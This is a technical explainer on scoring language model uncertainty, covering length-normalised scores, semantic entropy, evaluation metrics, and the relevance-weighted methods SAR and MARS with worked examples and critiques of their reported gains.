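# Weighting tokens by relevance when scoring language model uncertainty

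## How token probabilities become one uncertainty score

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. Uncertainty estimation turns these probabilities into a single number per answer that is meant to predict whether the answer is right. A question-answering system can use that number to decide whether to show an answer or pass the question to a person.

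The usual method averages over all the tokens in an answer, giving each the same weight. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) object to this in *MARS*, using the example of a question about which planet is known as the Red Planet. In the answer "Mars is known as the Red Planet", only "Mars" answers the question, but "the" has the same weight. Relevance weighting gives a larger share of the score to the tokens that carry the meaning. MARS finds these tokens by their effect on the answer, while SAR, from *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), finds them by deleting one token at a time. Both methods change the weights in an older calculation, which this section explains first.

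### From tokens to the probability of an answer

Models of this kind are autoregressive: the probability of each token depends on the question and on every token already written. Let x be the question, s an answer of L tokens, and pᵢ the probability that the model gave to the i-th token when it wrote it. The sequence probability is the product of all L of them:

P(s | x) = ∏ pᵢ

Most papers work with logarithms instead. The surprisal of a generated token is −ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave it. Surprisal is 0 for a token with probability 1, about 0.92 at a probability of 0.40 and about 4.6 at 0.01. Because the log of a product is the sum of the logs, the surprisals of an answer's tokens add up to −ln P(s | x).

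Surprisal, which some papers misleadingly call "token entropy", differs from entropy proper, which is an average over every token the model might have written at that position. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared the two on speech recognition and machine translation, pooling the probabilities of several models. For spotting bad English-to-German translations, the surprisal of the written tokens scored 45.8 and the entropy at each position scored 28.1, on a scale where 0 is useless and 100 is perfect. They attribute the gap to entropy including the probabilities of tokens the model never wrote, which are largely irrelevant in translation because the same sentence can be translated in many ways.

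Sequence probability has an obvious defect as a score, which is that it shrinks with every token. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81; ten give 0.35. The length-normalised score (LNS) removes this by averaging the log-probabilities with equal weights, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

LNS(s) = (∏ pᵢ)^(1/L), or in logarithms (1/L) Σ ln pᵢ

The more familiar perplexity is the reciprocal of that geometric mean and ranks answers in the same order. The literature calls this method Confidence when a system scores only its single most likely answer and samples no others.

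LNS is popular, but it is not settled whether scores should be normalised for length at all. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that normalisation has little theoretical justification and assumes that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. In their tests it made a large difference on CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage and has reference answers of varying length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, where the reference answers to general-knowledge questions are mostly a word or two. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found normalisation harmful in practically every setting except one in which they scrambled the input. A new method that outperforms LNS may therefore still do no better than the unnormalised product of token probabilities.

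### Scoring several answers at once

A model that would give a different answer on a second try is presumably less reliable than one that would repeat itself. Predictive entropy (PE) captures this. In principle it is the entropy of the distribution over all possible answers, −Σ P(s | x) ln P(s | x), but nobody can list all possible answers, so in practice one samples B of them and averages their total surprisal:

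PE(x) ≈ −(1/B) Σ ln P(sⱼ | x)

The length-normalised form, LN-PE, divides each answer's surprisal by its own length before averaging:

LN-PE(x) ≈ −(1/B) Σ (1/Lⱼ) ln P(sⱼ | x)

Neither form can distinguish a change of wording from a change of mind. A model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" has a high PE and no real doubt about the capital. Semantic entropy (SE), which Kuhn and colleagues introduced to deal with this, is an entropy over groups of sampled answers that mean the same. Two answers belong to one group if each entails the other when read together with the question, and a small language model trained to recognise entailment makes that decision. It agreed with the researchers' own labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and

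SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

with the sum running over groups. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with three answers to the question about France. If "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 with or without grouping. Replace "Rome" by "It's Paris" and the ordinary entropy stays at 0.94, but the first two answers now form one group with probability 0.9 and SE falls to 0.33.

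When only samples are available, semantic entropy (SE) can be estimated by averaging −ln P(c | x) over the groups found, where c is a group of answers with the same meaning and x is the question. Read literally, this rule counts each group once, so two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20, while their entropy is 0.33. The resulting values are better used to rank questions by uncertainty than treated as entropies in the strict sense.

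SE removes only some of the noise that comes from wording. It calculates a group's probability by adding up the probabilities of the sampled phrasings in that group, and each phrasing's probability is still a product that includes the probabilities of its function words (those that mainly serve grammar, such as "the", "of" or "is"). Kuhn and colleagues concede that their measure "will still pay too much attention to non-keyword likelihoods".

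### Changing the weights

All of these scores are built on one number per answer, and it is this number that relevance weighting replaces. In the general form that Bakman and colleagues give, each token probability is raised to a weight of its own before the multiplication:

score(s) = ∏ pᵢ^(wᵢ), or in logarithms Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ

The formula gives the sequence probability when every weight is 1 and LNS when every weight is 1/L. A relevance-weighted score uses the same formula with a larger wᵢ for tokens that contribute more to the meaning. As long as the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted geometric mean, so it lies between the lowest and highest token probabilities in the answer. It can replace LNS in Confidence, LN-PE or SE.

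To illustrate what the weights can do, suppose a model is asked which planet people call the Red Planet and answers "It is Mars". It is then asked to name the capital of Australia and wrongly answers "It is Sydney".

| Answer | Token probabilities | Surprisals | Score with equal weights (LNS) | Score with weights 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Mars" (right) | 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.11, 0.05 | 0.699 | 0.907 |
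| "It is Sydney" (wrong) | 0.90, 0.99, 0.40 | 0.11, 0.01, 0.92 | 0.709 | 0.436 |

Each answer contains one token at 0.40. In the first it is "It", because the model could equally have opened with "Mars" or "The planet". In the second it is "Sydney", and the remaining probability is on other cities. Equal weights ignore where the low value falls, so the wrong answer scores slightly higher. With a weight of 0.9 on the last token, the right answer rises to about 0.907 and the wrong one drops to about 0.436. A weight of 0.35 on the last token, with the rest split evenly between the first two, is enough to reverse the order because the two answers were nearly tied under equal weights.

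The reweighting assumes that uncertainty about content is signal and uncertainty about wording is noise. Bakman and colleagues make this point with their own example, where the words other than "Mars" mainly serve syntax or make the answer sound human. The invented example satisfies the assumption by construction, but real answers may not.

Relevance weights can hide a model's uncertainty, most clearly when it concerns a negation. Suppose a model answers a question about a drug in pregnancy with "It is not safe", and the four words have probabilities 0.95, 0.98, 0.55 and 0.97. Most of the doubt is about "not", the word that reverses the answer's meaning. Equal weights give a score of about 0.84. A scheme that treats "not" as a function word, giving 0.85 of the weight to "safe" and 0.05 to each of the others, raises the score to about 0.94 and hides the doubt about whether the drug is safe.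 Hedges raise a similar problem, because the choice between "It is Canberra" and "It may be Canberra" concerns how firmly to assert the answer, which is relevant to a measure of uncertainty.

These failures come from particular weights, not from the formula. A fixed list of function words could not give "not" the weight it deserves, but a method that measures each token's effect on meaning could. Token order causes a harder problem. If the candidates are "an elephant" and "a rhinoceros", the model chooses between them when it generates the article. After "an", "elephant" may have a probability close to 1. The uncertainty is then in the article, and because removing the article barely changes the meaning, weighting tokens by meaning would not recover that uncertainty.

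Weighting also cannot recover uncertainty that is missing from the token probabilities. If the model had written "It is Sydney" with token probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.95, any weights adding up to 1 would have produced a score of at least 0.90. Farquhar made the same point about semantic entropy in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

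### How researchers test a score

To test an uncertainty score, researchers run a model on questions with known answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and check whether the wrong answers received higher uncertainty scores. They usually summarize the result with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random correct answer is scored as less uncertain than a random incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. (Kuhn and colleagues print this definition with the direction reversed.) For the Mars and Sydney pair alone, equal weights give an AUROC of 0 and relevance weights give an AUROC of 1.

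The values are less extreme on real data. With a 30-billion-parameter OPT model and ten samples per question, SE reached 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings among the samples, without using probabilities, reached 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, then, most of the signal comes from agreement between samples, so better token weights can improve SE only a little.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures what a user gains by discarding uncertain answers. One removes the answers in order, most uncertain first, and plots the accuracy of those that remain against the fraction removed. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, define it by the areas A under such curves:

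PRR = (A(score) − A(random)) / (A(oracle) − A(random))

The oracle is an ideal ordering that removes every wrong answer before any right one. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random removal, and a negative value is worse than random. Malinin and Gales use a variant in which reference texts replace the rejected outputs. When answers are marked simply right or wrong, this variant equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information beyond the AUROC. If rejected answers are discarded instead, the pool shrinks, and each mistake among the most confident answers counts for more as removal continues. PRR and AUROC can therefore disagree about which method is better. On TriviaQA with the model LLaMA-3 8B, Kang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.799 and a PRR of 0.652 for SE, against 0.809 and 0.645 for Eccentricity, a method based on the similarity of sampled answers.

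Both measures depend on marking answers as correct or incorrect, which is hard when answers are free text. Kuhn and colleagues count an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, exceeds 0.3. Under the common version of Rouge-L, which balances precision and recall, the wrong answer "The capital is Sydney" passes with 0.75 against the reference "The capital is Canberra", because the two share three of their four words. The correct answer "The planet known as the Red Planet is Mars" fails with 0.2 against the one-word reference "Mars". Other studies compare the numerical representations of the answer and reference, commonly with BERTScore or BLEURT, or use a judge model to mark the answer against the reference, as Bakman and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. A judge model handles paraphrase better but has its own biases.

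The kind of marking error matters more than the number of errors. If a marker flips labels at random with probability p, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the AUROC becomes AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p, a formula that is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. One flip in ten turns 0.80 into 0.74. Random flips pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but, given enough questions, don't change how the methods rank. Systematic errors do change the ranking. For example, a marker that marks long answers wrong inflates the AUROC of any score that rises with length, such as total surprisal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that any bias shared by the score and the marking distorts the AUROC in this way, with length the most severe case so far.

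Ielanskyi and colleagues found that overlap measures rank the methods differently than judge models do, both on CoQA and on SQuAD, another set of questions about passages. Choosing the marking rule to suit perplexity raised the share of tests in which perplexity ranked among the top three methods from 12.5% to 44.4%. With a single judge model, the measured AUROC still had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, about as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation.

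AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the answers, so cubing every score in the table above would change neither. Even when both are high, an LNS of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such answers are right, and the scores of all possible answers do not add up to 1. Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC over calibration measures, which compare stated probabilities with actual frequencies, partly because a model supplies a probability for each wording, and nobody can sum over every way of stating the correct answer. A user who wants a probability has to fit a mapping from scores to probabilities afterwards. Two standard techniques, isotonic regression and Platt scaling, learn this mapping from answers already marked right or wrong, so errors in the marking carry over to the probabilities.

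## SAR: relevance measured by deleting a token

*Shifting Attention to Relevance*, by Duan, Cheng and colleagues, weights each token by how much the answer's meaning changes when that token is deleted. The paper was posted in 2023 and published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. In its example, the question is "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" and the answer is "density of an object". Deleting "density" removes the key information, while deleting "an" barely changes the meaning, so "density" should count for much more in the score.

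"Shifting Attention to Relevance" proposes three scores. TokenSAR weights the tokens within an answer by relevance, SentSAR gives more weight to sampled answers that resemble the other samples, and SAR does both. Much of the published gain comes from SentSAR, which does not weight tokens by relevance.

### The deletion test

Take a question x and an answer s of L tokens, z₁ to z_L. For each token zᵢ, the method forms two texts: the question followed by the full answer, and the question followed by the answer without zᵢ. A similarity model g compares the two and returns a number between 0 and 1. The relevance of the token is

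R(zᵢ) = 1 − |g(x + s, x + s without zᵢ)|

Duan and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, already trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. It is a cross-encoder, so it reads both texts together and outputs one rating for the pair. Both texts include the question because a short answer often means little without it.

The raw values are then divided by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and each weight multiplies the surprisal of its token:

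wᵢ = R(zᵢ) / Σ R(zₙ)

TokenSAR(s) = Σ wᵢ (−ln pᵢ)

TokenSAR is the general weighted formula from the previous section with the sign reversed, so exp(−TokenSAR) is a weighted geometric mean of the token probabilities. With several samples, the average TokenSAR across them replaces LN-PE.

The table works through the density example with invented probabilities and similarities.

| Deleted token | Probability | Surprisal | Similarity after deletion | Relevance | Weight | Contribution to TokenSAR |
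|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.079 |
| of | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| an | 0.85 | 0.163 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| object | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.188 | 0.010 |

The model assigns a high probability to "density" but a much lower one to "of", since it could have stopped after one word. With equal weights, "of" accounts for 83% of the surprisal, and the geometric mean probability is 0.62. TokenSAR raises the mean to 0.86 by giving "of" less than 4% of the weight, but "of" still accounts for 39% of the weighted total because its surprisal is so high. Reweighting therefore reduces the influence of a very improbable function word but doesn't remove it.

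The weights do not depend on the token probabilities. If two language models write the same answer to the same question, split into the same tokens, those tokens get the same weights even if the models assign them different probabilities.

Normalising the weights makes tokens comparable within an answer and, as in LNS, reduces the effect of length, but the weights then express only relative relevance. The token in a one-token answer always has a weight of 1, so TokenSAR equals plain surprisal. Reweighting can therefore do little on a dataset such as TriviaQA when the model answers in a word or two. Duan and colleagues found that SAR ranks differed most from LN-PE ranks for medium-length and long answers.

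### How much uncertainty the irrelevant tokens carry

To show that equal weighting is a problem in practice, Duan and colleagues measured how surprisal is distributed across tokens of different relevance. They sampled ten answers to each CoQA question from OPT-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters. For each token, they calculated the relevance and the uncertainty proportion, which is the token's share of its answer's total surprisal. They then sorted the tokens into ten bins covering equal ranges of relevance and compared the uncertainty proportions across bins.

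Most tokens had low relevance, and together they accounted for most of the uncertainty because there were more of them. If an answer has eight function words with a surprisal of 0.10 each and two content words with 0.15 each, the function words account for 73% of the total, although each is less uncertain than either content word. In the paper's data, tokens of high relevance likewise had slightly higher uncertainty proportions on average than the others. The paper's opening illustration, in which "of" has an extremely large uncertainty, is therefore not typical of function words.

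The measurement also doesn't account for whether the answers were correct. If function words added about the same surprisal to every answer, they would dominate the total but leave the ranking unchanged. They make the ranking worse only when their surprisal varies between answers for reasons unrelated to correctness.

A short piece of algebra shows why this matters for TokenSAR. Write hᵢ for the surprisal of token i and h̄ for the average surprisal in the answer, which is the quantity that LN-PE uses. Because the weights add up to 1,

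TokenSAR(s) = h̄ + L · Cov(w, h)

where Cov(w, h) is the covariance between weight and surprisal across the tokens of the answer. If relevance and surprisal are unrelated within an answer, the second term is zero and TokenSAR equals the unweighted average. The OPT-13b measurement found only a weak relation on average. TokenSAR can still reorder answers that depart from the average in different directions, as the density example does, but the measurement gives no reason to expect a large effect across a dataset.

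Duan and colleagues repeated the analysis for whole answers. They defined the relevance of a sampled answer as the sum of its similarities to the other samples, each weighted by that other sample's probability. Irrelevant answers carried more uncertainty both in total and on average, which is a stronger result than the one for tokens. It is less informative than it seems, though, because an answer to which the model gave a low probability has a high surprisal by definition and is also likely to be unlike the other samples.

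### SentSAR and SAR

SentSAR uses this agreement between samples to adjust the probability of each answer. For sample sⱼ out of K, it calculates

E(sⱼ) = −ln [ P(sⱼ | x) + (1/t) Σ g(sⱼ, sₖ) P(sₖ | x) ]

with the sum running over all the other samples, and then averages E over the K samples. The constant t, which the paper calls a temperature, controls how much the other samples count. (The equation as Duan and colleagues print it has the probability of sⱼ inside the sum as well. The version here follows their definition of relevance, which uses the probability of the other answer.)

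Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and three samples are "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "Sydney", with probabilities 0.50, 0.10 and 0.20. Let the similarity be 0.9 between the first two and 0.3 between either of them and "Sydney", and set t to 1. The bracket comes to 0.65 for "Canberra", 0.61 for "It is Canberra" and 0.38 for "Sydney". "It is Canberra" had the highest surprisal, at 2.30. Its similarity to "Canberra" helps lower its score to 0.49, close to the 0.43 for "Canberra", and "Sydney" becomes the most uncertain answer at 0.97.

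SentSAR has the same purpose as SE but, as *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes, it replaces SE's binary entailment decisions with a continuous similarity score. This avoids a yes-or-no decision about near-paraphrases, but it also means "Sydney" gets some support from "Canberra" simply because both are Australian cities, which SE would not allow.

Duan and colleagues set t to 0.001, which multiplies the support from other samples by a thousand. The answer's own probability then practically drops out. What remains is mostly repetition: if eight samples out of ten are identical, each has seven neighbours at a similarity near 1. The exact value of t made little difference. On CoQA with OPT-13b, SentSAR had an AUROC of 0.720 at 0.001, 0.719 at 1 and 0.714 at 10. (The caption attributes these figures to TokenSAR, but they match the SentSAR results elsewhere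 in the paper, and TokenSAR does not depend on t.)

SAR uses the SentSAR formula but replaces each probability P(s | x) with exp(−TokenSAR(s)), as restated in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025).

This substitution adds both relevance weighting and length normalisation to SentSAR, so comparing SAR with SentSAR does not show which change helped. SentSAR uses the plain product of token probabilities, while exp(−TokenSAR) is a weighted mean and does not shrink with length. In the density example, the product is 0.15 and the weighted mean is 0.86. An answer of 30 tokens at 0.8 each has a product of about 0.001, so in SentSAR it adds almost no support to the answers it resembles. In SAR it adds as much as a short answer with the same token probabilities.

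### Where the gain came from

Duan and colleagues tested the scores on language models from 2022 and 2023: pre-trained OPT and LLaMA models with up to 30 billion parameters, instruction-tuned models such as Vicuna-13b, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Ielanskyi and colleagues and *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* have since tested the scores again.

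For the open models, the researchers generated one answer with each model by always choosing the most probable token, and marked it right or wrong. They then calculated the uncertainty from five or ten further samples. Besides CoQA and TriviaQA, they used 1,000 questions from SciQ, a set of science questions written by crowdworkers.

The table groups the average AUROCs by how each score calculates an answer's probability and whether it adds the similarity to other samples. The instruction-tuned averages cover four models on two datasets. The pre-trained averages cover six models on CoQA and two of those models on TriviaQA, with an answer counted as correct if its Rouge-L is above 0.3.

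| Probability of an answer | Instruction-tuned, alone | Instruction-tuned, with similarity between samples | Pre-trained, alone | Pre-trained, with similarity between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.675 (PE) | 0.727 (SentSAR) | 0.643 (PE) | 0.696 (SentSAR) |
| Mean with equal weights | 0.644 (LN-PE) | not tested | 0.712 (LN-PE) | not tested |
| Mean with relevance weights | 0.678 (TokenSAR) | 0.724 (SAR) | 0.715 (TokenSAR) | 0.742 (SAR) |

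Comparing samples helps in every case that can be checked from the table. It adds 0.052 and 0.053 to the plain product, and 0.046 and 0.027 to the relevance-weighted mean. SE reached 0.653 on the instruction-tuned models and 0.731 on the pre-trained ones.

Token weighting alone helps much less. TokenSAR is 0.003 above LN-PE on the pre-trained models and 0.034 above it on the instruction-tuned models. LN-PE is the fairer comparison for the weights, since both scores are means and differ only in how they weight the tokens. But length normalisation hurt on the instruction-tuned models, and PE, which doesn't use it, is within 0.003 of TokenSAR there. Relevance weights alone would therefore have added almost nothing to the better of PE and LN-PE in each case.

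The combination looks better on the pre-trained models, where SAR exceeds SentSAR by 0.046. The table has no row for SentSAR with equally weighted means, which would show how much of this difference comes from length normalisation and how much from relevance weights. For PE on the same models, replacing the product with an equally weighted mean improved the score by 0.069, and adding relevance weights improved it by another 0.003. If the two steps contributed in similar proportions inside SAR, most of its advantage over SentSAR would come from length normalisation. On the instruction-tuned models, SAR is 0.003 below SentSAR.

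In a larger set of results on the pre-trained models, which includes SciQ and uses a higher Rouge-L threshold of 0.5, TokenSAR has an average AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.681 for LN-PE, over 14 combinations of model and dataset. More than half of the total gain comes from OPT-2.7b on SciQ, where the AUROC rises from 0.635 to 0.711. On CoQA, both scores average 0.704 over the six models.

Changing the rule for marking answers affected the results more than weighting the tokens did. Duan and colleagues also marked answers by sentence similarity, counting an answer as correct if a smaller version of RoBERTa rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.5. The averages for the six pre-trained models on CoQA are as follows.

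| Score | Marked by Rouge-L above 0.5 | Marked by sentence similarity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PE | 0.683 | 0.679 |
| LN-PE | 0.704 | 0.646 |
| SE | 0.703 | 0.639 |
| TokenSAR | 0.704 | 0.631 |
| SentSAR | 0.698 | 0.699 |
| SAR | 0.728 | 0.646 |

The models, questions and scoring methods are the same in both columns. Under Rouge-L, SAR is the best of the six scores, well ahead of PE. Under sentence similarity, PE beats SAR and TokenSAR falls below LN-PE on all six models. The scores that do well under sentence similarity are the two that use the unnormalised product and so depend on length. A marking rule that tends to reject long answers would produce this pattern, as the previous section explained, but the published figures do not test that explanation.

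The ranking reverses even more sharply on OpenAI's models. Across text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on TriviaQA and SciQ, SentSAR averaged 0.832 under Rouge-L, against 0.729 for SE. The paper's claim that the new methods beat the baselines by 10.3 points on commercial models comes from this gap. When Duan and colleagues instead had a language model rate the similarity between each answer and the reference, SentSAR fell to 0.688, the lowest of the five scores tested, while SE reached 0.739 and SAR 0.740. TokenSAR beat LN-PE by 0.034 with Rouge-L and by 0.013 with the language model's ratings.

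### The similarity model and its cost

Every relevance weight depends on the similarity model's score, so replacing that model changes the definition of relevance. Duan and colleagues also used MiniLM and MPNet in place of the RoBERTa cross-encoder. These models turn each text into a vector separately and compare the vectors, so the full answer can be encoded once and reused for every deletion. A cross-encoder has to process the pair again for each deletion, but it can take both texts into account as it does so.

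The similarity model's output range also affects relevance. Duan and colleagues define similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, where the absolute value in the relevance formula has no effect. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026), which describes TokenSAR for models that take images as well as text, gives a scale from −1 to 1. Keeping the absolute value on that scale would give a relevance of 0.2 to a deletion that lowered the similarity to −0.8, but a relevance of 1 to a deletion that lowered it only to 0 and so changed the meaning less.

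Duan and colleagues measured running time on 1,000 SciQ questions with Vicuna-13b and one A40 graphics processor. For each question, generating five samples took 4.09 seconds and calculating the token probabilities took 1.19 seconds, for a total of 5.28 seconds with PE. Grouping the answers for SE added 1.5 seconds, for a total of 6.78, and comparing them for SentSAR added 2.58 seconds, for a total of 7.86. With only two samples, SentSAR took 2.64 seconds, half the time of PE with five. They argue that the method is efficient because it needs few samples. On CoQA with OPT-13b, SAR reached 0.750 with five samples and 0.753 with ten.

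The timings cover SentSAR but not TokenSAR or SAR, so they leave out the deletion test. SentSAR compares whole answers in pairs, so five samples need ten comparisons. The deletion test needs one comparison for every token of every sample, so five answers of 20 tokens need 100. These comparisons are independent and can run in batches, but each includes the question and nearly all of the answer. Doubling the length of an answer doubles the number of comparisons and lengthens each one. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity calculations may add latency and that the method needs token probabilities, which rules out models that return only text.

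### Where deletion gives the wrong weight

Deleting one token at a time measures what the answer loses when all the other tokens remain. If the answer contains the same information twice, deleting either copy loses nothing. Suppose a model is asked who developed general relativity and answers "Einstein, Albert Einstein". The surprisal of choosing Einstein falls on the first "Einstein", but that token gets a low relevance because the answer still reads "Albert Einstein" without it. Deleting any other token also leaves the answer recognisable, so all the relevance values are low, and small differences between them determine the weights after normalisation.

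The question can make an answer redundant in the same way. When the question is "Is the capital of Australia Sydney or Canberra?", the similarity model's input already contains both names. Deleting "Canberra" from the answer removes the choice, but the word still appears in the question, so the rated similarity may stay high. Including the question helps when an answer repeats the question's wording, because the repeated words get little weight.

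Names cause a different problem because many span several tokens. Suppose a model answers "It is Canberra", is certain of the first two words and gives the name a probability of 0.50. If the name is one token with a weight of 0.90, the weighted geometric mean is 0.54. If the name is instead two tokens, "Can" at 0.50 and "berra" at 0.99, which share that weight equally, the mean rises to 0.73, although the probability of the whole name has barely changed. The second token is almost certain once the first is written, but deleting it damages the name just as much, so it takes weight from the uncertain first token. With equal weights for all tokens, the mean rises less, from 0.79 to 0.84. Drug and disease names often split into several tokens, so the problem matters for MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of medical exam questions on which Duan and colleagues also tested their method.

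How well this method handles negation depends mainly on the similarity model. A good measure of meaning would give "not" a large weight, but a similarity rating may stay high when two sentences on the same subject contradict each other. The answer "It is not safe" from the previous section has token probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.55 and 0.97, and the similarities after deleting "It", "is" and "safe" might be 0.97, 0.98 and 0.50. If the similarity after deleting "not" is 0.30, the word gets a weight of 0.56 and the score is 0.71. If it is 0.85, the weight drops to 0.21 and the score rises to 0.86, slightly above the 0.84 that equal weights give.

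Even with a perfect similarity model, TokenSAR could give large weights to tokens that affect an answer's meaning but don't help answer the question. A model asked where a physicist was born might reply "She was born in Warsaw in 1867". Deleting "1867" changes the meaning substantially, so the year gets a large weight, even though the question was only about the place and a wrong year would leave that part of the answer correct. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* draws this distinction between TokenSAR, which emphasises semantically significant tokens, and MARS, which emphasises tokens that help answer the question. Bakman and colleagues make the same objection to TokenSAR, using an answer about the Burj Khalifa as their example.

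## MARS: relevance measured by effect on the answer

MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring) also removes parts of an answer to see what they contribute. Bakman and colleagues presented it at the same 2024 conference as SAR. TokenSAR measures how similar the shortened answer is to the full one, whereas MARS estimates whether the shortened answer would still answer the question. MARS should therefore give little weight to "1867" in the earlier answer about where a physicist was born.

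MARS, like TokenSAR, is a scoring function that can replace LNS. Bakman and colleagues note that it could also replace TokenSAR inside SAR.

### Judging whether one answer can replace another

MARS relies on an existing model, BERT matching (BEM). *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) introduced BEM to grade the output of question-answering systems. BEM takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns the probability that the candidate can replace the reference. It was trained on 9,090 human-rated pairs of answers to SQuAD questions.

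The raters followed an asymmetric definition of equivalence, which suits a deletion test. A candidate answer counts as equivalent to the reference if it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or superfluous, so it may leave out filler. For example, "rain" cannot replace "infrequent rain" as a description of the weather in Southern California, but "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question already asks which teachers are retiring.

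MARS gives BEM the language model's full answer as the reference and the answer with one phrase removed as the candidate, so it does not need the correct answer. If BEM returns o, the raw importance of the removed phrase is 1 − o. *LUMOS* (2026), which adopts MARS as its uncertainty score, describes the reference as the ground-truth answer, which BEM usually takes but MARS does not use.

BEM agreed with the human raters on 89.8% of test pairs, compared with 82.9% for a measure of word overlap, both with tuned thresholds. In a separate comparison, giving BEM the question as well as the two answers raised its accuracy only from 89.3% to 90.7%. Either few SQuAD pairs depend on the question or BEM makes little use of it. Which explanation is right matters for MARS, because its advantage over TokenSAR is supposed to come from judging each phrase against the question.

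The deletion test also gives BEM input unlike its training data. Bulian and colleagues trained it on short answers that other systems extracted from Wikipedia passages, and warn that equivalence between long answers may be harder to determine. MARS gives it whole sentences with a phrase missing, such as "is known as the Red Planet".

### From raw importance to weights

Before deleting anything, MARS uses Flair, an existing model, to divide the answer into units such as noun phrases and verb phrases. In "Hamlet is written by William Shakespeare", it then deletes "William Shakespeare" as a unit. Deleting only "William" would make that word look unimportant, because "Shakespeare" would still identify the author.

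A softmax turns the raw values into importances that add up to 1:

uₖ = exp((1 − oₖ)/τ) / Σ exp((1 − oⱼ)/τ), with τ = 0.01

The constant τ is a temperature. At τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 between two phrases becomes a ratio of e⁵, or about 148, so one phrase usually gets nearly all the importance.

TokenSAR divides by the sum instead, which preserves ratios. Suppose an answer is so redundant that deleting any one of its three phrases does little harm, and the phrases have raw values of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. Dividing by the sum gives the first phrase half the weight. The softmax gives it 36%, and this nearly even split is more sensible because the differences are probably noise.

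The softmax does worse when a question has two parts. Suppose the question is when and where the physicist was born, and BEM returns 0.02 for the answer without "Warsaw" and 0.10 for the answer without "1867". Both values mean the shortened answer fails. BEM's output is the probability of a yes-or-no verdict, so the gap need not mean the place matters more than the year. But the softmax gives "Warsaw" about 3,000 times the importance of "1867", so any doubt about the year has little effect on the score.

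The final weight of token i in an answer of L tokens is half uniform and half importance:

wᵢ = 1/(2L) + uᵢ/2

Here uᵢ is the token's share of its phrase's importance. The MARS score is therefore the square root of the product of LNS and the importance-weighted geometric mean. Each token's weight lies between 1/(2L) and 1/(2L) + 1/2.

For the answer "It is Mars", Bakman and colleagues report importance scores of 0.017, 0.017 and 0.956. If each word is one token, the weights are about 0.175, 0.175 and 0.645. The table applies these weights to the token probabilities from the opening example, assuming that "Sydney" gets the same weight as "Mars".

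| Weights on the three tokens | "It is Mars" (right) | "It is Sydney" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (LNS) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| MARS: 0.175, 0.175, 0.645 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Invented: 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

MARS puts the two answers in the right order, but the uniform half of the weighting makes the gap smaller than it was with the invented weights. The uniform half also limits the damage when the importances are wrong. In the earlier answer "It is not safe", most of the doubt was about "not". If all the importance went to "safe", the MARS score would be 0.90, compared with 0.94 from the weights that treated "not" as a function word and 0.84 from equal weights. However, the uniform half also keeps some noise in the score. In "density of an object", TokenSAR gave the improbable "of" less than 4% of the weight, while MARS must give it at least 12.5%.

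When the whole answer is a single phrase, such as "Albert Einstein", that phrase has an importance of 1, which its tokens share equally. Each of the L tokens then has a weight of 1/L, and MARS is identical to LNS.

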